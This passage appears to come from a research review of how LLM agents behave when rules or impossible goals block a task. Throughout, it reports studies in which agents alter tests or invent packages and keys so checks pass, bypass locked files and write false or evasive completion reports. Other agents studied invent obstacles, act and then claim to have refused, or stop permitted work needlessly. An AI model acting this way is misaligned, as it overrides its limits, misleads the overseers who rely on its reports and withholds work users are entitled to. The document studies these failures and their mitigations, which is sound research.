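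A language model judged whether the agent intended to carry out the undesired action and whether it succeeded. Across nine models, the intention rate averaged 80.8% and the completion rate averaged 41.3%. Contradictory and infeasible tasks had the highest intention rate, 87.4%, but the lowest completion rate, 28.9%, partly because nearly half were impossible. Some small models seemed safer only because they were less capable. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, showed the intention in 88.8% of tasks but completed only 17.7%.

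These figures include agents that waste effort without necessarily breaking a rule, such as one that scrolls endlessly through a video site for a clip uploaded before the site existed, so they aren't rates of rule-breaking. They also don't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced it.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it anyway

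Agents often break rules that they have already seen. In 98.3% of cases where agents under pressure broke a rule in an internal document, the rule had appeared on screen before they first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, Lee and colleagues found that the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

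Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs. Seven of the 11 models that committed violations rated at least 82% of those runs as unethical. A model may recognise a violation afterwards but not apply that judgement while pursuing a target, so testing its knowledge of rules is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

### False reports

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The software's tests could pass only if the agent invented a substitute or altered the tests. Qwen3.5 Plus did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt included an explicit rule. The systems running the agents marked most of these runs as successful, so anyone relying on the final status would have thought the software worked.

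Agents can also hide a violation after completing a task. Lee and colleagues had another language model examine the final reports from 178 violations that happened only under pressure to finish. In 60 reports, the agent claimed to have followed the rule. In 49, it described what it had done without calling it a violation, and in 2 it left the violation out. In the remaining 67, the agent disclosed the violation, and in 43 of those it also gave a justification.

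Agents often falsely claim success on ordinary tasks as well as impossible ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents designed to signal when they had finished, 75.8% of failures on a set of personal-app tasks involved a false claim of completion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and that 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, depending on the model.

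An agent can also admit that it failed but lie about why. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play a bank employee who must help customers but has no permitted way to give them what they want. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels, the researchers increased the pressure and removed honest ways out, such as admitting to being an AI or retracting an earlier claim.

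GPT-4o invented no obstacles in 360 turns at the first four levels. In longer tests at two of the higher levels, it invented obstacles such as system faults in six of eight sessions, between 1 and 30 times in each of the six. Giving it the correct information helped only before the inventions had become established, but each of these recovery tests was run only once.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour spontaneous, but two of the lower levels had already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at similar excuses. Each level added to the agent's instructions, so the model may have been following those hints. The experiment shows that removing an agent's honest options can be dangerous, but it is weak evidence about how often agents invent excuses without such encouragement.

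### Stopping and saying why

Giving an agent an acceptable way to report failure can greatly reduce rule-breaking. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's pass rate on the realistic tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Matter combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simple agent system built for the study, neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in any of 16 runs. One of the existing systems also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. The samples are small, but *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar effect when tools failed. Agents invented a result or an excuse in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state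 cut that rate to about a tenth.

An explicit rule is sometimes enough to stop agents from bypassing a restriction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested agents at 100 points in coding tasks where they needed to change a locked file. Without an explicit rule, agents bypassed the lock in 87% to 94% of cases. A rule against doing so eliminated the bypasses for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not for Kimi K3.

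The wording of the instructions can also affect whether an agent tells anyone about the problem. Under Zhang's strict instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the conflict to a human in all 13 ordinary runs. Under wording based on ImpossibleBench, which included an instruction to stop, it referred the conflict in none of 7 runs. It left the protected tests alone in both cases, but a user would learn more from the referral.

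### Recognising when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to stop. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces and services. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse the other or ask for clarification. In 166 pairs, the agent can spot the problem before starting, for example because an instruction is missing. In the other 97, it can discover the problem only while working, for example when two sources disagree.

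An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini correctly handled more of the tasks that models should do (90.5% to Opus's 76.5%), while Opus correctly handled more of those they should refuse (79.0% to Gemini's 65.4%).

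On the tasks that agents should have refused, Liu and colleagues found four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead without refusing | 19.7% |
| The agent acted and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but especially misleading, because the user may think nothing has changed. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Like the agent stranded at the pharmacy, they took a step that made sense only if they could finish the plan. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had seen the evidence but continued.

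### Finding another permissible route

Researchers have much less evidence about permissible alternatives, partly because many of their tasks don't offer one. Matter removed a necessary component from each of three real software projects but left a legitimate copy in a public source. The agents recovered all three components correctly. In a fourth project, they needed a secret key they couldn't obtain, and they invented one. So agents that can find a permissible route to the original goal won't necessarily stop when there isn't one.

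*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes an agent that began to unlock a protected file, reread the rule, left the file's contents unchanged and put its change in a file it was allowed to edit. This is a single run in which the agent only partly obeyed the rule, but it shows that an agent can look for another route after meeting a restriction.

The clinic trip achieves something less valuable than the original goal, and neither case is quite like that. Unfinished-Bench comes closer, because agents can often complete part of a task without touching the protected item. But its violation rate is the same for an agent that completes the permitted part and one that does nothing.

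### Which studies detect needless refusal

Counting only violations misses agents that stop too early, as the errand showed. The table shows which of the main experiments also check whether agents do permitted work.

| Study | What counts as failure | Check for needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing an impossible task | Performance on the original, solvable tasks |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Intending or completing an undesired action | None |
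| Li and colleagues | An intentional violation | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Mishandling either task in a pair | A matching task that the agent should carry out |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Inventing an obstacle | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Changing a protected item | A version in which no rule forbids the action |
| Matter | Passing tests without the real package | A complete project that the agent can set up |
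| Zhang | Editing a protected test | None |

In Lee and colleagues' check, the 12 models took the permitted action in 88% of runs on average. GLM 5.3 did so in 94.3%, so its low violation rate wasn't due to inactivity. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did so in only 63.9% and often used no work tools, so some of its apparent compliance was failure to do the job. In security tasks, the average across all models was 67.3%. The researchers did not pressure the models to finish in this check, so it doesn't show whether pressure also reduces needless caution.

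Stricter instructions don't always make agents less useful. Zhong and colleagues found that such instructions made no significant difference to performance on the original short problems, and that letting agents ask for human help reduced performance only slightly. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents noticeably worse at legitimate work.

Even the paired tasks can miss the failures of the three designs that stop too early on the errand. A goal-only planner delivers the medicine when breaking in is allowed and stays home when it isn't, so it would pass a test that rewards acting in the first case and refusing in the second. To catch this failure, the test would need to include the clinic and give more credit for bringing the weaker remedy than for staying home.

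### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the direction of search

None of these experiments shows whether a model searched forward or backward. An agent that breaks a rule when the normal route is blocked could have found that action by searching in either direction. The record of what it did would look the same, because an agent has to carry out a plan from beginning to end. It may also have repeated a pattern from its training without searching.

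An agent's explanation doesn't establish whether it planned forward or backward. Agents cited the user's goal in 83% of the violations that Lee and colleagues sampled, but both kinds of planner use goals. Shayegani and colleagues also observed agents whose actions didn't match their written reasoning.

Researchers also can't tell which way a model searched from its failure to find a permissible alternative, because a planner that considers only the goal would miss the clinic whether it planned forward or backward. To find out, they would need evidence from inside the model, such as the probe results that revealed routes forming in the Sokoban network.
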